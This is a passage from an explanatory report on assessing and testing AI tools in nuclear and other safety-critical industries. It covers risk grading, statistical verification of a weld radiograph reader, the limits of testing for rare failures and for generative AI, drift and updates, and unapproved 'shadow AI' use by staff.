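| Information | Provides information for people to interpret | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, while a person can intervene | Medium |
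| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions with little oversight | High |

The second combines the effect of a failure on safety functions with the chance that somebody will notice it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if conventional monitors would easily pick it up or if it would be obvious to a person. Undetectable failures include those that take in-depth human analysis to find, and outputs that are plausible but wrong.

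The isolation assistant rates low in the first table because it only gives advice, but high in the second because a draft that leaves the shut-off disconnected has a significant impact on a safety function and looks like any other draft. A manager in a hurry could apply the first table correctly, stop there, and miss the high rating.

Adelard describes the autonomy grades as relative and warns that even an informative or advisory system could pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical operations. Such a system gets a low grade because it has no authority to act, but the grade is reassuring only if the person who does have authority can recognise a bad suggestion. That can be hard. Adelard notes that people find missing information much harder to spot than wrong information, and that a company may have introduced the AI to increase throughput or use less skilled staff. A dutyholder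 would do better to grade each use with both tables and keep the higher result.

The tables also have a limited scope. Adelard designed them for control and instrumentation systems involved in running a plant, so they apply to the engineering route only by analogy. The difficulty shows in the four stages by which Adelard would introduce AI into the nuclear industry:

1. Systems with minimal direct effect on safety, such as maintenance predictions and chat assistants.
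2. Safety-related systems that conventional limits and monitors can keep within safe bounds.
3. Systems that are harder to monitor, where the consequences of failure are tolerable, for example because the plant can fall back to a safe state.
4. Safety-critical systems under tight constraints, where the dutyholder can show that using AI reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Adelard puts language models that help to generate safety documents in the first stage. In describing that stage, it also warns that unchecked AI-generated software or hardware designs could significantly affect operation. The low-risk label therefore depends on the check, and the dutyholder needs evidence that the check works before relying on the label.

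Neither table includes how often the AI fails, although risk normally combines likelihood with consequence. Adelard leaves frequency out because it may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data, and because it can change when developers retrain the model. The failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a crack detector misses 1% of cracks in familiar welds and 40% in unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the cracks are in unfamiliar welds, it misses 1.8% of all cracks. If a new contractor's work raises that share to 20%, it misses 8.8%, almost five times as many, even though the model has not changed.

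This is a fair reason for not inventing a number, but without one the tables give the same grade to a tool that makes a dangerous error every week and one that makes it every ten years. Bye says analysts still have to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bye also notes that AI engineers may be pleased with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Even a rough error rate from tests could rule out a tool that is plainly not good enough. The grade is best used to decide how much testing to require, and it can't replace the test results.

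### Setting the criteria and making the decision

The dutyholder should write the acceptance criteria before seeing how well the tool performs, because otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves. Adelard advises specifying the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which may differ between types of error. For the isolation assistant, clumsy wording in one draft out of ten might be tolerable, but a single missed source of petrol in the trial should halt approval, a difference that an average score would hide.

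Under some criteria, an engineer must inspect the pipework in person before approving a draft, and somebody must test the shut-off before the tank returns to service. The test would reveal the disconnected motor whether the assistant, the engineer or the fitter made the mistake. The criteria should also list the events that suspend approval, such as a change of model or a dangerous omission that a reviewer catches by luck.

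ONR expects dutyholders to be able to judge whether a supplier's AI meets their needs and to understand how it could fail, but acknowledges that these skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector. The decision to use the AI needs people who understand the AI and people who understand the job. It would be unwise to leave it to the manager whose department saves the drafting time. Whoever is responsible for safe isolation on the site should have the power to refuse, and a high grade should trigger a review by someone outside the project.

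On the evidence above, the site could sensibly let the assistant draft procedures only for equipment whose failure or faulty isolation would have minor consequences, and only if engineers still walked the pipework. For the shut-off valve, an engineer would write the procedure and use the assistant only to look for differences. The site would refuse any arrangement in which drafts went straight to fitters. It has to be willing to refuse, since the three regulators acknowledge that the consequences of some failures would be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

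### The generator that might be replaced too early

A much simpler assessment appears in December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work. In the guidance's fictional example, a company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. It hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%.

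The example has a clear goal and measurable targets, which is more than many business cases have. But the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. The AI could also miss a developing fault, and if the generator supplies backup power to a safety system, that could leave the system without power in an emergency. "Reliable predictive failure detection" is among the requirements but has no figure attached, while the targets for downtime and cost are precise. The company could meet both targets for a year or two by skipping maintenance that the generator needed.

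The three regulators follow the consequences of a similar use further, with an example in which AI analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant to find work that the operator could reduce. The turbine is not a safety system, but if less maintenance makes it trip more often, the reactor trips more often too, and each trip places a demand on the reactor's protection systems. Suppose those systems fail on 1 demand in 10,000. If trips rise from one a year to three, the yearly chance of a trip without protection rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, even though the protection systems are unchanged.

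Alongside the fictional generator assessment, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to understand both false alarms and missed detections, and to consider established technology before AI. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The guidance is voluntary, however, and a busy company may be more likely to copy the worked example than to apply the surrounding advice to it.

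### A mock safety case for a plant monitor

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has tried a more demanding exercise called RegLab, in which regulators, operators and technologists examine a proposed technology together. About 30 of them met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They considered an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The participants started with a problem statement, developed a use case, and then wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material, and environmental protection, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They examined the mock case over two workshops.

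In Adelard's autonomy table, a monitor that only reports anomalies is low risk. But the participants also considered using AI to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. At the petrol tank, that would be like raising the normal filling level because a model now monitors the gauge. The monitor would still only provide information, but the company would have a smaller safety margin, so a missed anomaly would matter more. The participants therefore stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

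According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants also discussed whether the AI could justify its own conclusions. They concluded that explainability helps but is insufficient where the safety implications are high. That seems right, since an operator may understand an explanation without being able to tell that it is wrong. They also wanted high-quality, representative data, and tight boundaries to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

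RegLab shows that people from different countries and professions can agree on what to ask about a proposed system. Because its case was hypothetical, the exercise could not show how often a real monitor misses anomalies or whether this kind of assessment would have predicted those misses. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025) lists the use of AI in developing safety cases among the topics for 2026 and 2027, which would bring the exercise closer to the engineering route.

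### Incomplete requirements, scarce data and the cost of delay

Assessors judge a system against its requirements, but the requirements for AI are often incomplete. ONR acknowledges that the risk assessment then lacks a clear reference point, which makes failures harder to identify. The problem is partly inherent, because companies tend to choose AI for tasks that nobody can fully specify. For example, no one can write down everything that makes an isolation procedure good.

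It is easier to write down what would make a draft dangerous. A site can require a locked valve or other barrier between the open pipe and every source of petrol, a pressure check before staff open the pipe, and a step to restore each protection they disable. An engineer can check any draft against these rules without knowing how the model produced it. The rules cover only the dangers people have thought of, so the objection is still partly right. That is a reason to approve narrow tasks whose dangers people understand well, and to refuse general permission to "support maintenance".

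The lack of operating data is a more practical problem. ONR wants dutyholders to compare AI with the alternatives, but notes that there is often little real-world evidence to base the comparison on. There may be little data on the alternative either. A site that has never counted the mistakes in its engineers' isolation procedures cannot tell whether an AI assistant makes more. It could start by having engineers and the assistant draft procedures for the same past jobs, then asking reviewers to mark them without knowing which is which.

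Cautious use can provide more evidence. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommended introducing AI in phases to build confidence and experience. In its later sandbox report, ONR suggests starting with stricter controls where reliability is uncertain and relaxing those that prove unnecessary. This is reasonable as long as the dutyholder looks for errors and records them. A first year with no recorded errors may only mean that nobody noticed them, and it is weak evidence about rare errors.

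Delay is the hardest objection to answer where AI would take people out of danger. ONR's sandbox examined a proposal to sort nuclear waste using image recognition. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million and remove people from harm. But the existing manual process sends no items down the wrong disposal route, while the AI's detection performance is about 80%. A separate gamma detector verifies the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. As described, the detector would catch items the AI had wrongly picked out but not those it had missed, so something else would have to check the remaining waste.

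The assessor can weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from going ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manual task injures one worker every two years and a robot would end those injuries. A six-month delay for an assessment would then lead to 0.25 injuries on average. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the robot has a flaw that would injure five people, using it without an assessment would lead to 0.5 injuries on average. The assessment would prevent more injuries than the delay allows if it has a better than even chance of finding the flaw when there is one. With a more dangerous manual task or a less dangerous robot, the delay could allow more injuries than the assessment prevents.

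Restricting how AI is used can sometimes avoid most of the delay. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed enclosure in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If AI did the handling, the risk that it would damage the enclosure might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. The assessor would still have to consider what happens if the machine gets stuck, because sending somebody in to free it could be more dangerous than the original job.

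The case for introducing the isolation assistant quickly is much weaker. Fitters will still open the pipe whoever writes the procedure, so the assistant removes nobody from danger, and the main loss from delay is engineers' time. The case would be stronger if a shortage of engineers had created a backlog of overdue safety maintenance. The site would then have to weigh the danger of leaving the work undone, and compare the assistant with other ways of clearing the backlog, such as hiring more engineers.

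## Testing an AI component, and testing it again after changes

Acceptance criteria are useful only if someone can check whether the AI meets them. One of the two cases in ONR's 2026 sandbox trial shows what this involves for narrow machine learning. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering using AI to read weld radiographs, which are films that can reveal gas pores or unfused metal inside a weld. A missed defect could eventually lead to a leak of radioactive material.

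A radiographer currently reads the films. Under the proposal, one AI component would look for defects and another would sort them into "actionable" and "acceptable". A radiographer would then examine every film with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the films the AI had cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at 95% confidence. ONR estimates the benefit at about £20 million for a typical new-build project.

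### From a hazard to a tested model

A high test score means little if the test measures the wrong thing or uses the wrong films. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which participants in ONR's trial studied, guards against this by linking each test to a hazard. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that its evidence is sufficient, and these arguments together form the component's safety case.

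In the scoping stage, engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the AI must help to meet. They then list the component's requirements in ordinary engineering terms, such as "identify actionable defects in radiographs of these welds". If a radiographer also reads every film, the requirements for the AI can be less strict, but the engineers have to allow for automation bias before relying on the radiographer.

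The requirements stage turns this list into measurable requirements, such as 90% detection at 95% confidence. These must cover both performance and robustness, which is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, such as an overexposed film. Experts then check, by review or simulation, that a model meeting these figures would make the system safe. They need to check which errors the figures count as equal. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30. Similarly, a single detection target counts missing a small pore the same as missing a long unfused seam.

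In the data stage, the team specifies what data it needs, justifies that specification, and logs how it collected and processed the data. It also checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure. Its training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use the model for women too. The team must produce three separate data sets: development data to train the model, internal test data to compare candidate models, and verification data that the developers never see.

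The learning stage produces the model, a log of the developers' main choices and the reasons for them, and the internal test results. In the verification stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model against every requirement. They record the results and how they kept the verification data hidden from the developers. Otherwise, developers could learn which films the model failed on and adjust it until it got those films right, without fixing the weakness that caused the failures.

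Finally, in the deployment stage, engineers install the model in the real system and test it in realistic operating scenarios. Besides the test results, they produce an "erroneous behaviour log" listing the errors they expect the model to make, so that they can design how the system responds. They must repeat this stage for every later update.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the whole process. That is a lot of paperwork for a small component, but it lets a reviewer trace a poor result to its source. If a weld-inspection AI misses defects in thick welds, for example, the reviewer can see whether the requirements left out thick welds, the data contained too few of them, or the model failed to learn from the examples it had.

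AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it does not catch mistakes in the hazard analysis. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. That suits the weld reader, but models that learn by trial and error needed an adapted method, which *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The examples on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page include a wildfire-detecting satellite, which its developers assessed in a simulated mission. These examples show that teams can complete the process, but they are weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

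### What 29 detections prove

Suppose the verification team shows the weld reader 29 films, each with a different actionable defect, and it detects all 29. If its true detection rate were exactly 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A model that detects exactly 90% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to detect all 29 cases, and a worse model has an even lower chance. This is what "90% detection at 95% confidence" means. The test needs at least 29 trials because with 28 the chance of passing would be 5.2%.

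If the AI misses one defect, the team needs more trials. The calculation now has to include the chance of exactly one miss as well as the chance of none. With 46 trials, a 90% detector would miss at most one defect with probability

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

so 45 detections out of 46 meet the target. With two misses, the team needs 61 trials.

Good models often fail the shortest test. One that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so its developers would do better to plan a longer test that allows some misses. They must choose the length in advance. A team that keeps adding films until the results meet the target, or keeps submitting new models, can pass by luck. If a company tried 20 models that each detected exactly 90% of defects, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score would be 62%. This is another reason to hide the verification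 data from the developers and use it only after they have settled on a model.

The trials also have to be independent. Developers often create extra images by rotating or cropping existing ones, which can help with training. But 29 rotated copies of one film are closer to a single trial than to 29, because a model that recognises the defect in one copy will probably recognise it in the others.

### Finding what the AI has missed

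A model that meets the industry target can still miss one defect in ten. Suppose a project produces 10,000 films, 100 of which show actionable defects. The model detects 90 of those and clears the other 10 along with thousands of films of sound welds.

A radiographer then reads a random 5% of the cleared films. Each missed defect has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the radiographer recognises every defect in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is therefore about 40%. To raise that chance to 95%, the radiographer would have to read about 26% of the cleared films. Even then, most of the missed defects would probably remain in the plant.

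A clean sample is also weak evidence that the AI is working well. Even if the AI had missed 58 of the 100 defects, about 1 sample in 20 would contain none of those 58. Sampling could therefore reveal a collapse in performance, but it cannot replace a second reading of the films or another inspection of the welds.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

A classifier typically gives each film a score, and its owner chooses the score above which a film counts as defective. The companies could miss fewer defects by lowering this threshold, but the AI would then flag more sound welds. Suppose that at one setting the AI detects 90 of the 100 defects and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 other films, which leaves the radiographer 189 films to examine. At a lower threshold, it detects 98 defects and wrongly flags 10% of the other films, which leaves 1,088 to examine.

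At five minutes a film, this means about 75 more hours of work to catch eight more defects. The extra work seems worthwhile because a missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material, and the radiographer still wouldn't have to review almost nine-tenths of the films. That judgment could change if robots automatically repaired every flagged weld, because they would cut into hundreds of sound welds and might introduce new defects.

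Overall accuracy hides this choice. A system that cleared every film would be 99% accurate here, because 99% of the films show no actionable defect. Counting each kind of error separately is more informative and allows a fairer comparison with people. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues use as an example, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times.

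To set the threshold, the companies need to know how the AI behaves on sound welds. But ONR reports that the models' training and test sets consist of images of each defect type, with no "normal" images. Films of defective welds also show some sound metal, so these tests may reveal some false alarms, but they can't show how often the AI would flag a completely sound weld. Such welds will make up most of its work, so the companies would need to add normal films before relying on an estimate of the radiographer's workload.

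### Too few defects to test on

Defective welds are rare in high-hazard industries, so there are few images of them. At the rate in the example above, collecting 29 actionable defects would take about 2,900 films. Those 29 would support a claim about defects in general, but not about each type. Suppose the AI detects 78 of 80 pores and 12 of 20 unfused seams. Its overall detection rate is a satisfactory 90%, but its rate for unfused seams is 60%.

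Testing each combination separately soon requires a large number of films. With three defect types, four wall thicknesses and two joint shapes, there are 24 combinations. At 29 defects each, the team needs 696 defects and about 70,000 films if every combination is equally common. In practice, some will hardly ever occur, so the team will need even more films. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that a road-sign reader has 16,856 combinations of sign, weather, time of day and partial obstruction, and accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They expect developers to identify the gaps in coverage and explain why those gaps do not matter.

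ONR suggests that companies decide early whether they can use data from other applications or synthetic images. A company could also make welds with deliberate flaws, radiograph them and cut them open to confirm what is inside. Any of these substitutes may not closely resemble real production data. For example, a model could score well on simulated pores because the simulator gives them unusually sharp edges, so at least some of the verification films should show real production defects.

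### Why testing cannot prove that failures are very rare

A company might want to stop sampling the cleared films altogether, and therefore require the AI to miss no more than 1 actionable defect in 10,000. The earlier method still works. The team needs enough successful trials in a row that a model with exactly that failure rate would rarely achieve them:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000

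As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials. If 1% of films show an actionable defect, collecting 30,000 defects would take about 3 million films.

Even this figure is optimistic, because it depends on the trials being independent and representative of real use, and on the testers always knowing the right answer. If the radiographers who labelled the films overlooked a defect, an AI that also overlooks it will be marked correct. In an eye-scan study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model had 30% fewer errors when the labels came from specialists who had resolved their disagreements rather than from a majority vote.

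The need for representative trials also conflicts with the need to find the model's weaknesses. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to include plenty of difficult but realistic cases that try to make the model fail. The failure rate on such data will not match the rate in ordinary use. A dutyholder therefore needs a random sample of real work to estimate how often the AI fails, and a separate set of hard cases to learn how it fails.

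Software engineers faced these limits long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time.

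Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how well an observer can predict software's reliability from failure-free operation alone. They showed that if the software has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Other good evidence, such as mathematical proofs or experience with similar products, can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all these sources together are not enough to show that software meets the most extreme reliability requirements.

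Strong claims are still possible for some systems. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each case very quickly. For small programs, testers can sometimes try every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, about 134 million combinations in all. There are far too many possible radiographs to test this way. The weld reader could probably process 30,000 films in a few hours, but nobody has that many films of known, independent defects to test it on.

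Cheaper computing does not remove this obstacle. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that companies could now run very long simulated tests. They argued that the main doubts were then about the simulation itself and the method of judging whether each answer is right. They also complained that there was little hard evidence about how well recommended development practices work. Likewise, a complete set of AMLAS documents does not guarantee that a model is reliable.

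Mathematical proof can sometimes go further than testing. Hawkins and colleagues describe how researchers used automated reasoning tools to check that a neural network for avoiding collisions between drones gave consistent alerts. But the proof has to concern something that matters in the real world. For example, researchers might prove that an image's label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, but this does not show that the AI can read a foggy film.

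Testing can realistically support a claim of 90% detection for the weld reader, and perhaps 99%, which takes about 300 failure-free trials. A dutyholder that needs much more must get it from other layers of protection.

### Why generative AI is harder to test

Most of this arithmetic depends on clear definitions of a trial and a failure. A defect on a weld film is either there or not. But when the assistant drafts an isolation procedure for the tank's shut-off valve, there may be several good procedures, and competent engineers may disagree about a doubtful one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that testers often have no stable right answer and instead compare the AI with existing people or systems that nobody formally certified.

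A language model can also give different answers to the same request. Suppose the assistant leaves out a valve in 1 of every 20 drafts of the procedure for a particular job. A tester who requests one draft has a 95% chance of getting one that includes the valve and recording a pass. The tester would need to request 59 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once, and the results would apply only to that job.

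Lee and colleagues note that the result depends not only on the model but also on the wording of the prompt, the documents the system retrieves, the tools it can use and the way people work with it. The site might test the assistant with carefully worded requests from the project team, and then find that a fitter on the night shift types "isolation for inlet valve, same as last time". Engineers can list the main ways in which films vary for the weld reader, but nobody can do the same for everything an employee might type into the assistant.

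For the same reason, a public benchmark score does not show how well a model will work at a site with its own requests, instructions and drawings. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about ordinary software in 1993. They wrote that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that no method existed for predicting its reliability in one setting from tests in another. A benchmark can still help a company choose which models to try.

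Dutyholders can reduce the problem by narrowing the task. ONR observes that a narrow model that looks for defects in radiographs is easier to validate than a general-purpose generative model. The site could test the assistant only for dangerous omissions. Engineers could list the correct isolations for 300 past jobs and compare the assistant's drafts with the lists. If the drafts omitted no isolations, the site could claim with 95% confidence that the assistant makes a dangerous omission in fewer than 1% of such jobs.

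In that test, the assistant may simply copy the approved procedure for a test job if that procedure is still in the site library it can search. The score would then measure how well it finds old documents, so the testers would have to remove those procedures first. They should also record the exact model version, instructions and document collection, since the result applies only to that combination.

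### Drift, updates and new uses

The mock safety cases in ONR's trial included a claim that the system meets its requirements initially and another that it will continue to meet them. Drift can make the second claim false, for example if a new detector makes the weld reader's films slightly darker.

Engineers can watch for such drift by comparing new films with the training data, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. They can also track the share of films the AI flags, but a fall from 2% to 1% could mean either that the welders have improved or that the AI has begun to miss half of the defects. To find out which, the company could keep a set of reference welds with known flaws and radiograph them every month. If the AI stops detecting flaws it used to find, the equipment or the settings have changed. Reference welds cannot reveal problems with a new type of weld, so the company still needs the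 radiographer's sample.

A hosted language model runs on its supplier's computers, and Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may change it without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. The new version may be better on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version made 6 errors in 200 test jobs and the new one makes 4. If 3 of those 4 are in jobs that the old version got right, reviewers who learned where the old version failed may look in the wrong places. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair to ordinary software can likewise introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so a long record without failures does not automatically carry over to the repaired version.

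A dutyholder can ask the supplier for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and enough time to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws the old version. ONR expects arrangements with suppliers to support secure and traceable updates. If the supplier will not agree, the dutyholder could run a model on its own computers or use the hosted model only for tasks where a sudden change would do little harm.

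Moving an approved tool to a new use can invalidate the evidence that supported its approval, even when the software is identical. ONR says that the dutyholder must reassess the tool, although lessons from the earlier use may speed this up. A good record elsewhere is limited evidence that the tool will work in the new use. Littlewood and Strigini use a simple model for development methods in which an observer who has seen n successes in n attempts, and has no other information, should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For five successful installations, the formula gives 6 in 7, assuming that the next installation is like the others.

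The new use may also be the same task with less protection. If the weld reader is first used to double-check a radiographer who reads every film, its misses matter only when the radiographer misses the same defect. If the company later lets the radiographer read only a sample of the films, almost every defect the weld reader misses will go undetected. Its detection rate is unchanged, but that rate was accepted on the assumption that the radiographer would read every film.

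### Deciding what to test again

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, and might discourage companies from fixing known problems. ONR recommends a proportionate assessment of whether a change affects the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. One way to do this is to find the earliest AMLAS stage whose evidence the change affects, and to review the work from there onwards:

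| Change | Earliest stage affected | Main work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on a new computer | Deployment | Confirm that stored films give the same results, quickly enough |
| Retrained model, same data requirements | Learning | Verify on films that the developers have not seen |
| New radiography equipment | Data | Collect new films, then repeat verification and perhaps training |
| New type of weld | Requirements | Set targets for the new welds, then collect data and test |
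| Radiographer stops reading every film | Scoping | Reconsider how much the plant can rely on the AI |

The size of a software change is a poor guide to how much review it needs. The last change in the table involves no new code, yet it calls for the most thorough review.

Medical regulators have gone further and let companies get some changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. It normally has to go back to the FDA for a significant change outside the plan.

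A plan for the weld reader might let the company retrain the model every six months on new films from the same equipment and types of weld. Tests would have to show, with 95% confidence, that each new version detects at least 90% of defects of each of three types, without flagging more sound welds than the current version. If the new version failed, the company would keep the current one. Changes to the equipment, the types of weld or the radiographer's role would need new approval.

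This would let the company improve the model without a long wait, and each new version would be judged against a pass mark fixed in advance. The main objection is that the regulator would be approving a procedure for judging models that do not exist yet, so a weakness in the test would affect every later version. The company would also need new verification films each time, because developers gradually learn what is in a test set they use repeatedly. Testing three defect types with 29 defects each would require 87 new defects every six months, or about 8,700 films at the earlier rate. A company that produces fewer films than that would have to retrain less often.

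Such a plan is a poor fit for a hosted language model whose supplier decides when to change it. The dutyholder can promise to test each new version before using it, but can keep that promise only if the supplier lets it keep using the old version until testing is finished.

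## Rules on who may use AI, and for what

A dutyholder can assess and test only the AI it knows about. Unauthorised AI use, which many writers call "shadow AI", means using an AI tool or feature that the dutyholder has not approved for the work, or using an approved one for an unapproved purpose. In such cases, nobody has worked out what a wrong answer could lead to or tested the tool on that kind of task, and the reviewer doesn't know there is AI output to check.

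A fairly small amount of hidden use can undo much of the benefit of a good check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site's engineers use AI in 200 calculations a year, and 10 of the results contain a dangerous error. When an engineer discloses the use of AI, a second engineer redoes the calculation from scratch, which catches 90% of such errors. Otherwise the calculation gets an ordinary review, which catches 50%. One dangerous error a year gets through if the engineers disclose every use, and three get through if they hide half.

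Such an error might arise in a pressure-relief calculation. The vessel that must never exceed 10 bar contains a liquefied gas, which would boil in a fire. A relief valve has to let the vapour out as fast as it forms, and an engineer asks a chatbot to help work out that rate. The fire supplies 3,000 kilojoules of heat a second and each kilogram of liquid takes 300 kilojoules to boil, so the valve must pass 10 kilograms a second. But a liquid takes less heat to boil at higher pressure. If the chatbot uses the figure for atmospheric pressure, 375 kilojoules, it will get 8 kilograms a second, and a valve chosen on that basis will be a fifth too small.

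### Four ways around approval

The engineer could ask a public chatbot on a phone, copy the answer into the company's calculation sheet and sign it. The sheet would not show where the 8 came from.

Employees can also use an approved tool for unapproved work. For example, a site might approve an assistant only for finding clauses in engineering standards. An engineer might find the right clause with it, then ask it to do the calculation too. The site's computer records would show only that an employee used permitted software.

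Software updates can introduce AI without anyone at the site choosing it. An update to the engineer's usual calculation program might add a feature that fills in missing properties of the liquid, and that feature might fill in 375. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers, at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators. Some complained that suppliers switched on AI features themselves. One said that a supplier could change the underlying model at any time without telling customers which one they were using.

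Finally, a contractor might do the calculation. For example, a design firm might send the site a calculation sheet on its letterhead, with a figure that one of its subcontractors got from a chatbot. Staff there would trust the sheet because they trust the firm, and they would not see that a chatbot was involved.

A rule against public chatbots would not cover the assistant or the updated program, and it would cover the subcontractor only if the contract repeated it. It might also miss tools that staff build themselves. Employees at one of the Australian operators had made their own AI systems for searching documents, and the operator found out only when they wanted to share them.

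### How common it is

Interviewees at 26 of the 27 Australian operators described unauthorised use of AI as common. Staff used public chatbots mainly to draft and summarise documents, including regulatory text, and to research regulations and technical subjects. Some had uploaded engineering drawings. One interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents and no unauthorised use of AI in safety-critical systems. That is only mildly reassuring, because an engineer can copy a chatbot's figure into a relief calculation without installing AI in any such system. The interviewees were also mostly describing other people's behaviour, so one manager's estimate that 80% or 90% of staff used such tools is only an impression.

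A large survey asked employees about their own behaviour. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. It found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work at least every few months. When asked how they got access to AI tools, 70% of users chose free public tools and 42% chose tools from their employer. (They could choose more than one answer.)

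The survey also asked how often people had used AI at work in certain ways. Including those who answered "rarely", 44% had broken their employer's policies or guidelines, 56% had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. The answers were anonymous, but some people may have been reluctant to admit to bad behaviour. Much of the survey dates from 2024, so it may also understate current use.

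Figures from smaller or less independent surveys vary widely. Microsoft found in October 2025 that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026). Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it has an interest in a high number. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. The two surveys covered different groups with different questions, and neither measured how often a hidden AI output ends up in a safety calculation. A dutyholder can assume from this evidence that some of its staff use AI without approval, but cannot estimate how many errors result.

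### What a workable rule contains

The centre of the rule is a register of approved uses, since a list of permitted software would leave out what each tool is for. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed that governance often concentrated on which tools and data employees could access and overlooked what they did with them. For the relief calculation, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
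|---|---|
| Tool | The site's engineering assistant |
| Version | The model, instructions and document library tested in March |
| Approved task | Compare a finished relief calculation with the company standard and list any differences |
| Excluded task | Supply a figure for the calculation |
| Permitted data | Calculation sheets and vessel data sheets, but no security-marked drawings |
| Conditions | The engineer finishes the calculation first, and a second engineer checks it without AI |
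| Approver | Head of process safety |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when any item above changes |

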